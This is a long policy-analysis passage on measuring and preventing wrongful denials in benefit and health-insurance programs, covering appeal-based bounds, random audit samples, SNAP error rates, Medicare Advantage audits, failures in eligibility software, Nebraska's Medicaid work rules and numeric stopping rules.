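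Finally, the auditor should read the vendor's contract, the reviewers' bonus rules and the managers' targets to find out whether anyone gains from a denial. Under WISeR, the company gains, since CMS pays it only when a request or claim is turned down. The reported 1% target at naviHealth would give individual employees an incentive to deny. A target for cases per hour can do the same when signing a proposed denial is quicker than overruling it.

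The head of Humata, the WISeR company in Oklahoma, told HFMA that the companies had no say in how CMS pays them, and the magazine notes that private insurers pay Humata differently. CMS could pay a fixed fee for each completed review, so that a company would earn as much from approving a patient's injection as from refusing it, and reduce the fee when reviewers miss planted errors. A flat fee also encourages companies to rush, so it would work only alongside the time logs and planted cases.

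## Measuring errors with audit samples and appeals

A payer that wants to know how many of its denials are wrong can count successful appeals or re-examine a random sample of cases. Counting appeals takes less work because the payer already has the results, but it can't give the error rate. For instance, the 90% figure in the Lokken lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare describes only the few patients who appealed.

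### What appeals leave unknown

The most complete appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. In a partial denial, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed denials.

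It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of the denials were wrong, but the figures show much less than that. Suppose, in round numbers, that patients appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 denials, they appeal 120, and the insurer overturns 96 and upholds 24. Nobody looks again at the other 880. If those were all correct, 96 denials were wrong. If they were all wrong, the total is 976:

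Lowest share wrong: 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6%

Highest share wrong: 9.6% + 88% = 97.6%

Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures can't show where in between the truth lies.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department, gives similar figures for skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers it covers denied 12% of requests for admission in June 2024, and patients appealed 18% of the denials. The table applies the same arithmetic to these figures and to KFF's figures for original Medicare.

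| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Original Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Original Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

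The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both figures without narrowing the gap.

Newer data are even less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace. The 67% isn't comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Federal rules didn't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the bounds. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish these counts.

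### Who appeals, and who decides the appeal

Appealed denials are representative of all denials only if the people who appeal have similar cases to those who don't. Someone with a strong case has more reason to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials more accurate than the overturn rate suggests. But a patient who is very ill, or whose doctor has no staff to handle the paperwork, may give up on a strong case.

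The share of denials that patients appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. A difference that large probably reflects more than the strength of the cases. Kaiser, for example, generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements without an appeal.

Patients also struggle to get the information they need. Gartner (2025) notes in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* that they may lack full access to their insurance contract or medical records and may not know who funds their plan. The chance of winning an appeal depends on the treatment. In state-regulated commercial plans in California, patients won more than 80% of appeals over Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. A patient who doesn't know that success rate might not appeal.

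The overturn rate also depends on how the insurer decides appeals, since the first appeal usually goes to the insurer that issued the denial. An insurer could halve its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals, without making its initial denials more accurate. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this makes insurers review first appeals more carefully, which may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturn more denials than insurers in Medicaid or the marketplace.

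### What a notice must say

A claimant can't usefully contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. In the earlier example, a language model recorded the home care aide's year-to-date pay of $9,800 as her monthly income. If the agency tells her only that her income is too high, she may assume the limit has changed. If it tells her that her pay stub shows income of $9,800 a month, against a limit of $1,800, she will see the mistake immediately.

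A notice should therefore include:

- the decision, the date it takes effect and the rule behind it
- the fact that decided the case, with the amount, the period and the source
- any document that is missing, and whether the agency asked for it before
- how to see the file, how to appeal and by what date
- whether payments continue during the appeal.

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives results from a sample of cases in which states denied, suspended or ended food assistance in fiscal 2023. The notice to the household was inaccurate in 18% of cases and unclear or too vague in 15%, with some overlap. States sent no notice in 7% of cases. Training slides from North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS (2023), list similar mistakes, such as giving the wrong reason for a denial or asking for documents that the household didn't need to provide. A family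 given the wrong reason may spend time proving something that isn't in dispute.

Bad notices can also make a payer look better. Fewer people appeal, so the payer overturns fewer denials and its records show fewer mistakes.

### Overturns based on new evidence

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The patient's condition may also have worsened since the denial, in which case both decisions could be right. A payer should record the reason for each overturn, because the remedies differ.

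| Why the payer overturned the denial | Was the denial wrong? | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The file already supported the claim | Yes | The software or the reviewer's work |
| A document was missing and nobody had asked for it | Yes | The step that should have deferred the case |
| The payer asked, but the claimant sent the document only on appeal | The claimant met the conditions, but the file did not show it | The request, the deadline or the notice |
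| The claimant's circumstances changed after the denial | No | Nothing |

These distinctions affect the bounds on the share of denials that were wrong. If a quarter of the overturns in the rounded example came from changed circumstances, the lower bound would fall from 9.6% to 7.2%. An insurer may also wrongly uphold a denial. If all 24 upheld denials were wrong, the upper bound would rise from 97.6% to 100%.

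### How to run an audit sample

Evidence sampling avoids the problem of who appeals because the payer chooses the cases at random. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Define an error in writing before anyone opens a file.** A denial can go to someone who met the conditions, rest on a fact the file doesn't support, or come with a faulty notice. Reviewers should record these separately, since each has its own rate.
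2. **List every decision from the period and draw cases at random.** The list has to include decisions that software issued alone and cases that the system closed for lack of a reply.
3. **Re-examine the source evidence without seeing the original decision.** The reviewer reads the pay stub itself instead of the income figure that the software extracted from it. She also doesn't see any risk score or recommendation, which could sway her judgement. If the file leaves a question open, she contacts the claimant, employer or clinic.
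4. **Compare her decision with the original.** A second reviewer, who also hasn't seen the original, should decide some of the same cases. If the two reviewers often disagree, the rule or the definition of an error is unclear.
5. **Estimate the error rate and its range.** The payer should also say how many cases the reviewers couldn't resolve. If they find 15 errors in 300 cases and can't resolve another nine, the share of errors in the sample is between 5% and 8%, before any allowance for chance.
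6. **Correct the errors.** A claimant whose wrongful denial turns up in an audit shouldn't have to appeal to get her money.

### How many cases to check

The earlier rule of thumb, that an error-free sample of n cases puts the upper limit near 3 ÷ n, follows from the chance of drawing no errors. If the true rate is p, that chance for 300 random cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it at 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

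p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

For a payer that makes a million decisions a year, that still allows for up to 10,000 errors.

It takes many more cases to estimate a rate precisely. To measure a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a payer needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases

Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point would require four times as many sampled decisions, or about 7,300. The sample needed hardly depends on the payer's size, so an insurer with ten million decisions needs about the same number as an agency with 200,000.

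Denials need a separate sample because they are often a small share of decisions. If 4% of decisions are denials, a random sample of 500 decisions will contain only about 20. Suppose all 20 turn out to be correct. The upper limit for denials is then:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The payer could truthfully report finding no wrongful denials in a sample of 500 decisions even if one in seven of its denials was wrong. To get 300 denials, it would need a general sample of about 7,500 decisions. Sampling denials and approvals separately would require only 600 decisions, 300 of each.

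The payer then has to weight the two results. Say that reviewers find 39 errors among the 300 denials (13%) and six among the 300 approvals (2%). The overall error rate is:

(0.04 × 13%) + (0.96 × 2%) ≈ 2.4%

Dividing the 45 errors by the 600 sampled cases would give an overall error rate of 7.5%, which is far too high because denials make up half of the sample but only 4% of decisions. The correct overall rate is a poor guide to errors in denials, so a payer should also publish the 13% error rate for denials, with its range of about 9% to 17%.

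A sample can also fill the gap that appeals leave. In the rounded Medicare Advantage example, nobody had re-examined 88% of the denials. Suppose that reviewers draw 300 of these and find 30 errors, or 10%. If the appeals were decided correctly, the share of all denials that are wrong is:

9.6% + (0.88 × 10%) = 18.4%

Allowing for chance in the sample, the range is about 15% to 21%. Checking 300 files has reduced an 88-point range to six points.

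### How SNAP checks its payments

US food assistance has the most developed audit of this kind. Each month, states draw a random sample of households receiving SNAP. As Chohlas-Wood explains, state auditors then re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances. A new interview might reveal the aide's undisclosed weekend job, which a check of her file would miss.

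Together, states review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program, reviews about half of them again, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*. The second review matters because states have an interest in finding few errors. States must also correct the mistakes they find by paying households what they are owed or recovering overpayments.

The payment error rate excludes small errors. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025) set the tolerance at $57 for fiscal 2025 and $58 for fiscal 2026. If the aide should get $200 a month but receives $250, the 2026 rate excludes the $50 error, although it adds up to $600 over a year. If she receives $260, the rate includes the $60 error.

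According to USDA (2026), the latest national rate, 10.62% for fiscal 2025, amounts to $10.1 billion. The rate includes honest mistakes by households and errors by the agencies, so it is not a measure of fraud, although it is often mistaken for one.

### How SNAP checks its denials

The payment error rate leaves out households that a state has turned away, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* requires a second sample of "negative cases" (denials, suspensions and terminations). The error rate in this sample is called the case and procedural error rate, or CAPER.

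This review is narrower than the one for payments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of negative cases*, the reviewer reads the case record to see whether it supports the reason the state gave in its notice. If the record doesn't settle the question, she may contact the household or someone else who knows the facts. If she still can't verify that reason, the decision counts as invalid, which rightly puts the burden of proof for an adverse decision on the agency.

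An audit reviewer starts from the agency's decision and reason, and doesn't have to interview the household if the record supports both. The anti-hunger advocacy group FRAC (2026) describes an applicant who can't reach a caseworker for her required interview. The state denies her application because she didn't complete the interview, and the reviewer counts the denial as correct.

Such cases could be common, because many denials aren't based on income. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarises a study of about ten years of data from one state. The state denied 35% of new applications and 32% of renewals because the household didn't complete some part of the process. The study doesn't show how many of these households were eligible. To find out, auditors would have to contact a sample of them and establish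 their income, as SNAP's auditors already do for households that receive benefits.

The latest available national CAPER, for fiscal 2024, is 43.81%. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists state rates from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. The measure counts late notices, unclear wording and missed procedural steps as well as wrong decisions, so FRAC is mistaken to read rates above 50% in some states as meaning that more than half of eligible applicants and participants there wrongly lost or failed to get benefits.

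The error rate depends heavily on the definition. In 2023, the CAPER was 44.5%, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases, and the record was insufficient in another 2%. The 17% isn't quite the share of households that were eligible, since a state may give the wrong reason for denying someone who fails a different condition. One badly worded template could sharply raise a state's rate if the state sent it to thousands of households, which might explain some of the differences between states.

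17% is still a poor result. When a state ends a family's food assistance, the stated decision has roughly a one in six chance of being wrong.

### When only payment errors carry a penalty

A high CAPER can require a state to write a corrective action plan, but it doesn't increase what the state pays, the way payment errors can under the new cost-sharing rule. States could earn bonuses for good performance, including a low CAPER, until Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. FRAC points out that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero.

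A less extreme example, with invented figures, shows the incentive. An agency pays $100,000 in benefits, including $7,000 in error. It also has 100 hard-to-verify applications for $200 each, 70 of them from eligible households.

| | Approve all 100 | Deny all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits issued | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Payment errors | $13,000 | $7,000 |
| Payment error rate | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| Benefits withheld from eligible households | $0 | $14,000 |

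Denying everyone does more harm in dollars, but it would reduce the state's share of benefit costs from 15% to 5%. The agency could also investigate the 100 cases properly, which would have the best outcome but require it to spend more on staff.

Some states seem to be responding to this incentive. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reported in July 2026 that some had tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. FRAC blames such practices for a large fall in participation, including a 50% drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. How much of the fall they explain is unclear, because the 2025 law that created the penalties also cut the programme in other ways.

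One remedy would be to estimate the benefits wrongly withheld and add them to the payment errors. In the example, denying everyone would then produce an error rate of 21%, against 10.8% for approving everyone. Denials would need a better review than they get now, because the auditor would have to work out what each household should have received. A simpler option is to tie a penalty to the share of inaccurate denials, excluding faults in notices and procedures. Whichever measure it uses, a payer should set targets for wrongful approvals and wrongful denials together, so that staff can't meet one by making the other worse.

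### Auditing insurers' denials

Insurers face no routine equivalent of SNAP's two samples, but the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has shown that the method works for them. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the office drew a stratified random sample of 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. The denials came from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers and were issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some cases.

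The investigators estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so original Medicare would probably have approved them. Of the denied payment requests, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, said that the audit gave a misleading impression because insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports 33 wrongful denials out of 247, or about 13%. AHIP is right that this is a small share of all requests, since 13% of the 5% denied is about 0.65%. But insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018, and at the same error rate about 195,000 of those denials would have been wrong.

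The sample's small size is a better objection. If it had been a simple random sample, 33 out of 247 would give a range of about 10% to 18%, which is wide but far more informative than the appeal figures.

The audit also identified causes of the errors, which an overturn rate doesn't show. Some insurers applied criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. Some said a request lacked documents when the file already contained enough records. This weakens the argument that appeals succeed mostly because of new evidence. Most of the wrongful payment denials happened because staff overlooked a document or the insurer hadn't programmed or updated its software correctly.

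Comparing the audit with appeals from around the same time gives a rough idea of the denials that nobody contested. KFF reports that patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers overturned about 6% of all denials. If all of those overturns count towards the audit's 13%, the error rate among unappealed denials was:

(13% − 6%) ÷ 0.925 ≈ 8%

If none of them do, because they all rested on new evidence, the rate was about 14%. Either way, the error rate among unappealed denials was far below the 80% overturn rate. But there were so many unappealed denials that they probably accounted for at least half of the wrongful ones. The Medicare Rights Center, which advocates for patients, also notes that many of the wrongful denials in the audit were never appealed.

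The inspector general returned to the subject in June 2026 but counted denials and appeals without re-examining the files. Such counts are useful for finding where errors may be. Half of all requests for skilled nursing went to naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict forecasts. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for requests insurers handled themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Insurers and their contractors also denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else.

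A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of more intensive care. According to MedCity News (2026), CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, while the other insurers denied 42%. Patients who appealed won 36% of the time, much less often than for skilled nursing. Only a review of the files could determine whether the large insurers are refusing care that patients need or the smaller ones are approving care that patients don't need.

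The 13% figure from 2019 may also be out of date. Since 2024, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from applying coverage criteria stricter than Medicare's own, which should have removed one of the main causes of wrongful denials. But insurers now deny a larger share of requests than in 2018. A new audit of about 1,090 denials, chosen at random from the four million that insurers issue each year, could measure a rate near 13% to within two percentage points.

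## Testing a system before launch and stopping it when it fails

An audit sample finds wrong decisions after a payer has issued them. If the rule or the code contains a mistake, the software repeats it in every case it applies to, and thousands of people can be affected before an auditor reviews a case. Such mistakes are easier to find before launch than most errors, because one well-chosen test case can expose them.

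### Errors that repeat in every affected case

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid. Before that, nurses had used their own judgement. Under the new system, a nurse recorded answers to a long list of questions about a person's health, and software used them to assign the person to a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

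The Verge reported in 2018 that the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. A separate mistake in how the code handled cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Lawsuits over the cuts exposed both errors. Correct code would also have lowered some people's hours, so a large cut didn't look like a fault, which probably helped hide the errors.

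The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017. In 2018 a lower court struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had adopted that rule without proper public notice and comment, an objection that would have applied even if the software had worked perfectly.

Tennessee's failure concerned who could have Medicaid at all. In 2019 the state moved to a new eligibility system, TEDS, built by the consulting firm Deloitte. People can qualify for Medicaid through many categories, such as low income, pregnancy or disability, so the software may end someone's coverage only if she fails all of them:

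ineligible = fails category 1 and category 2 and ... and the last category

If the program skips an eligibility category, it wrongly drops everyone who qualifies only through that category. In August 2024, more than four years after enrollees sued, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. He found that TEDS had failed to load some people's data, put some people in the wrong household and made wrong eligibility decisions.

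The most widespread error emerged in 2023, when states resumed regular Medicaid renewals after the pandemic. Federal rules require a state to renew each person automatically if its data show that she still qualifies. Many systems instead checked the household as a whole. Children can qualify at much higher incomes than their parents, so a child could lose coverage because the data didn't support renewing her mother and nobody returned the renewal form. After CMS told every state to check for the error, 29 states and Washington, D.C. reported it, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

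A short test would probably have caught each of these errors:

| Failure | Test case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | A person with cerebral palsy whose hours an expert has worked out by hand | The same hours |
| Tennessee | A person who qualifies only because of a disability | Coverage continues |
| Household renewals | A parent above her income limit and a child below his | The child's coverage renews without a form |

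### Launching in stages

The cheapest test is replay, in which the payer runs old cases with known answers through the new software and investigates every result that differs. Replay is good at finding miscoded conditions and missing categories, as long as the payer deliberately includes rare cases. It also depends on the old answers being right. Australia's Robodebt software would have passed a replay against past debts that people had also calculated by averaging.

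A new rule has no past cases to test it with, so staff have to make some up. Suppose the home care aide from the earlier examples now earns $2,300 a month and has a son, and the monthly income limits are $1,800 for her and $3,500 for him. The program should renew the son's eligibility and ask the aide for more information. Staff should write down the correct result before they run the program, or they may talk themselves into accepting whatever it produces.

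Next, the payer runs the software beside its staff on live cases, with no effect on anyone. This tests late data feeds, half-empty files and other mess that a tidy test set leaves out. In an invented run of 1,000 cases, the software and the staff disagree on 60. Senior examiners, who don't know which answer came from which, find the software wrong in 35 and the staff wrong in 25. They also check 200 of the 940 cases where both agreed and find four wrong, or 2%. The software's error rate is then about:

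(35 + 0.02 × 940) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 5.4%

Without that extra check, the payer would have estimated the rate at 3.5%. But no notices go out at this stage, so the payer can't yet learn whether claimants understand them.

Only a release to real claimants can show that. The group should be small and random, since volunteers or a single well-run office would make the results look too good. Among 500 people, a fault that affects one in 100 would hit about five. A fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing at all:

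1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Because these 500 people bear the risk for everyone else, a person should confirm each adverse decision before it takes effect.

The payer can then expand in steps, perhaps to 2,000 people and then 10,000, with an audit at each one. Some failures, such as jammed phone lines and mail backlogs, appear only with larger groups. The results also apply only to the process that was tested, so if the payer changes it between stages, as Britain's tax authority did after its child benefit pilot, it should go back to replay.

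### Nebraska's early start

Medicaid's work requirement is a current test of all these points. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that it could require roughly 18.5 million adults to prove that they work or do something similar, unless they are exempt. The usual standard is 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or an income of at least $580 a month. Most states must start in January 2027. Nebraska started with new applicants on 1 May 2026 and extended the rule to existing enrollees from 1 July.

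Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, thinks the work requirement will help people towards economic stability. "Why wait?" he asked in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). In Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*, he said Nebraska had an advantage because it owns its eligibility system, while many states depend on vendors to change theirs. But Nebraska launched a month before the federal government issued its detailed regulations. Its health department later told an advisory committee that it needed no significant changes to comply. Pradhan and Liss report that advocates and consultants expected other states to scrap months of preparation.

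Before the launch, the department ran a form of replay. It checked its records on about 70,000 people against the new rule to project how many had information about a qualifying activity, according to slides from Nebraska DHHS (2026). This method can show how many people have no information in the databases, but not how many of them work.

Gonshorowski said that income and healthcare data could settle 74% of cases without paperwork, which would leave about 18,000 people to send documents. *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in* (Becker's Payer Issues) also cites an earlier estimate that about 30,000 would have to act. Both totals are forecasts, not counts of people who had to send documents.

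The state released its first results in September. The table combines Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), Nebraska Appleseed's *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* and NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

| Results through August 2026 | New applicants | Existing enrollees |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or dropped under the work rule | 557 | 533 |
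| Share of these recorded as not providing requested information | 84% | 92% |
| State's measure of success | 86% met the rule or were excluded from it | 93% kept their coverage |

About 960 of the 1,090 people, or 88%, therefore lost or failed to get coverage because something was missing from their file:

(0.84 × 557) + (0.92 × 533) ≈ 958

Georgetown CCF, a research centre critical of the requirement, attributes these losses to red tape rather than to people failing to work. That is plausible but goes further than the data, because the recorded reason shows only that the state lacked proof. Some of these people may have been working and some may not, and nobody has published a check of how many were. Missing paperwork was also a common reason for losing Medicaid in Nebraska before the rule. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that it accounted for 53% of people dropped in one month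 of 2025, though that figure covers every kind of termination.

Of the 2,449 enrollees who renewed their coverage because they met the work rule, 97% did so through the $580 income test, which wage databases can often confirm. Only about 70 qualified in another way, such as by volunteering, studying or working enough hours at very low pay. Perhaps few people rely on those routes, or perhaps many do but can't easily prove it.

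Another 4,434 applicants failed to enroll for "any other reason", a category the state hasn't explained. The 86% success figure probably leaves them out, since 557 refusals would be 14% of only about 4,000 applicants. Many of the 4,434 may simply have earned too much for Medicaid. But if all of them had been stopped by paperwork for the work rule, the success rate would be about 41%:

(0.86 × 4,000) ÷ (4,000 + 4,434) ≈ 41%

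A spokesman told NPR that the rollout "has been very successful". Clinics and advocates in the state blame poor training and too few staff for a series of problems. The governor had said the state would not add workers for the new rule, and in July he froze hiring across the government.

Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with newly diagnosed kidney cancer, told NPR that a hospital informed him he was no longer insured. A call-centre representative then told him he hadn't met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and put off seeing a specialist. The rule exempts people whose medical condition significantly impairs their ability to comply and people in drug treatment, which McCreary had left in March. According to Nebraska's slides, one exempt month since the last renewal is enough, so he may have qualified on both grounds. A test case with a recent cancer diagnosis and no wages would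 show whether the software checks for such an exemption before anyone sends a notice.

Nebraska phased in its checks to some extent, because it checks existing enrollees only at renewal, roughly 5,800 a month. The state could have used each month's group to review the results and decide whether to continue. But News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska DHHS reviewing federal rule on Medicaid work requirements* (2026) reports that the state declined a call to pause in June. Minutes of a July meeting, published by Nebraska DHHS, show that the department was still gathering outcome data after the renewal checks had begun. That month, an advocate quoted by News From The States was asking how many applicants the state had denied since May. Officials may have been watching their own figures, but outsiders had no data for judging whether the state should continue or stop.

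Early results may also make the system look better than it is. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) describes a "soft start" in which Nebraska accepted people's own declarations, and warns that the state could stop doing so.

### The federal grace period

On 13 November 2026, CMS offered states more time before they must enforce the Medicaid work requirement. Through 30 June 2027, a state may assess whether people meet the requirement without denying or ending anyone's coverage solely for failing it. CBPP's *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* explains that the state must still ask people about the requirement. The advocacy group Families USA had already recommended much the same approach to Nebraska in *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*.

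States must decide by 11 December whether to delay enforcing Medicaid work rules (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). By 20 November, four planned to do so, including California and Connecticut (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). For supporters of the requirement, a drawback of the delay is that people who actually don't comply will keep their coverage for up to six more months.

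CMS urges all states to test the whole process, from data matching to notices and decisions, and to see how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. The grace period is a good time for these tests. It is like running the system alongside staff, except that real people receive the requests. A state can learn whether letters arrive, whether uploads reach the right file and how long replies take. The response rate is less useful, because people have less reason to answer when nothing will happen if they don't.

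A state could make much better use of the months by contacting some of the people its system would have dropped. Suppose the list has 10,000 names. Caseworkers draw 300 at random and try to reach them by phone, through clinics or at home. They find that 120 are working or exempt and 120 are neither, and they can't reach the other 60. Between 40% and 60% of the sample would then have lost coverage wrongly:

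120 ÷ 300 = 40%

(120 + 60) ÷ 300 = 60%

With these invented figures, turning on enforcement would wrongly cut off at least 4,000 people, give or take about 550 due to chance. Nebraska could still do the same with the 958 people it recorded as not providing information.

Federal reporting won't automatically produce this number. Slides from KFF (2026) list what states must send CMS, including processing times, the outcomes of eligibility decisions and counts of people who comply, but the list doesn't include the share of denials that were wrong. A state could report every listed measure on time while its software repeated the same mistake. CMS can ask for more and can order corrective action if a state reports poor data or fails to follow the rules.

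### A stopping rule with numbers

A payer should decide what would make it stop before it launches. Once a system is running, each bad result invites an explanation, and officials who have announced a success find it hard to reverse. A simple rule is to audit 50 randomly chosen denials and halt automatic denials if five or more are wrong. If p is the true share of wrong denials, the chance of halting is one minus the chance of finding four or fewer:

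P(halt) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)]

P(k) = C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 50.

| True share of denials that are wrong | Chance that one audit halts the system |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 13% | 80% |
| 20% | 98% |

The rule rarely stops a good system and almost always stops a very bad one, but it is less reliable for systems in between. The 13% row matches the share of Medicare Advantage denials that federal auditors found to be wrong in 2019. A system with that error rate would pass one audit in five.

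Repeating the audit every week makes it more likely to catch a bad system. A system with a 10% error rate has only about an 8% chance of passing three audits in a row. But false alarms also add up. Over 52 weekly audits, a system with a steady 2% error rate has about a 15% chance of at least one needless halt. That risk seems acceptable when a halt means a few days of manual work. A payer that finds it too high could require six errors instead of five to trigger a halt, but it would then miss more bad systems.

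Reviewers can stop as soon as they find the fifth error, since the remaining files can't change the result. Michigan reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone. At that rate, an auditor would have found five errors in about six files.

When a claim is denied because a document is missing, the audit should count the denial as wrong if nobody looked for the document or if the claimant turns out to qualify. Otherwise, a system like Nebraska's could pass the audit because each file lacks the document.

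Counting errors isn't enough to catch faults in the code, because a fault may affect only a small group. If people with cerebral palsy made up 1% of denials, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time, and rarely more than one. So when reviewers trace even one wrong denial to the rule or the software, the payer should halt every denial that uses that logic and look for everyone it has affected. Under this policy, finding one child dropped because of her mother's income would have been enough to trigger a halt.

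### Who can halt the system, and what happens to past decisions

A named person should have the power to halt the system. She should not have built or bought it, and her pay and budget should not depend on its savings. She needs a deputy for when she is away, direct access to the audit results and written authority to stop denials without the project sponsor's permission. Vendors and caseworkers should be able to report suspected faults to her directly. Robodebt kept running after tribunals had ruled against its method because nobody who read those rulings had both the duty and the power to act on them.

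Even a well-placed official may hesitate, so the software should also stop issuing denials by default. Its permission to issue them could expire every Friday unless someone outside the project enters the week's audit result. A cancelled or late audit would halt denials, whereas in most systems they would continue. The sponsor could still argue for a restart, but she would have to give her reasons in a signed statement.

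When a payer halts a system, it should stop new denials, immediately suspend scheduled cuts, debt collection and closures, and keep existing payments going. Staff should take over pending applications, starting with those from people who are in treatment or have no other income. Automatic approvals can continue if the fault doesn't affect them.

If the payer records the version of the rules and the data behind every decision, it can find people the system has already wrongly denied by rerunning the affected cases through the corrected software and listing those whose result changes. Otherwise, staff have to reopen every case decided since launch.

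Correcting only the audited files would leave most of the harm unrepaired. If the system has issued 1,000 denials and reviewers find five errors in a sample of 50, the system has probably wrongly denied about 100 people, about 95 of them outside the sample. Where the fault affects existing benefits, the payer should restore them before re-examining each case, as states had to do for the households in 2023. It should also pay what it withheld, refund any money it collected and reopen appeal deadlines. The letter should say plainly that the payer made a mistake, because someone like McCreary may still think he has no insurance and be putting off a scan.

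Before restarting the system, the payer should add the failed cases to its replay set and run the whole set again. It should then restart with a small group. If it goes straight back to full volume, a new error introduced by the repair may not be found until the next audit.

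## What the checkpoints cost and what they prevent

Every check takes staff time, and some also take claimants' time. The example below, in which all figures are invented, applies two of the main checks to one month of claims: human review of denials and risk-based checks of approvals.

### One month of claims

A payer receives 100,000 claims, of which 90,000 are valid. With no checks, its software wrongly denies 2% of the valid claims (1,800) and wrongly approves 20% of the invalid ones (2,000). It therefore issues 9,800 denials and 90,200 approvals.

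Suppose a person reviews every denial for 30 minutes before it goes out:

9,800 × 0.5 hours = 4,900 hours

If reviewers catch 70% of the wrongful denials, they avert 1,260 of them, with about 3.9 hours of review for each one averted. Reviewers spend most of those hours on the 8,000 denials that were correct.

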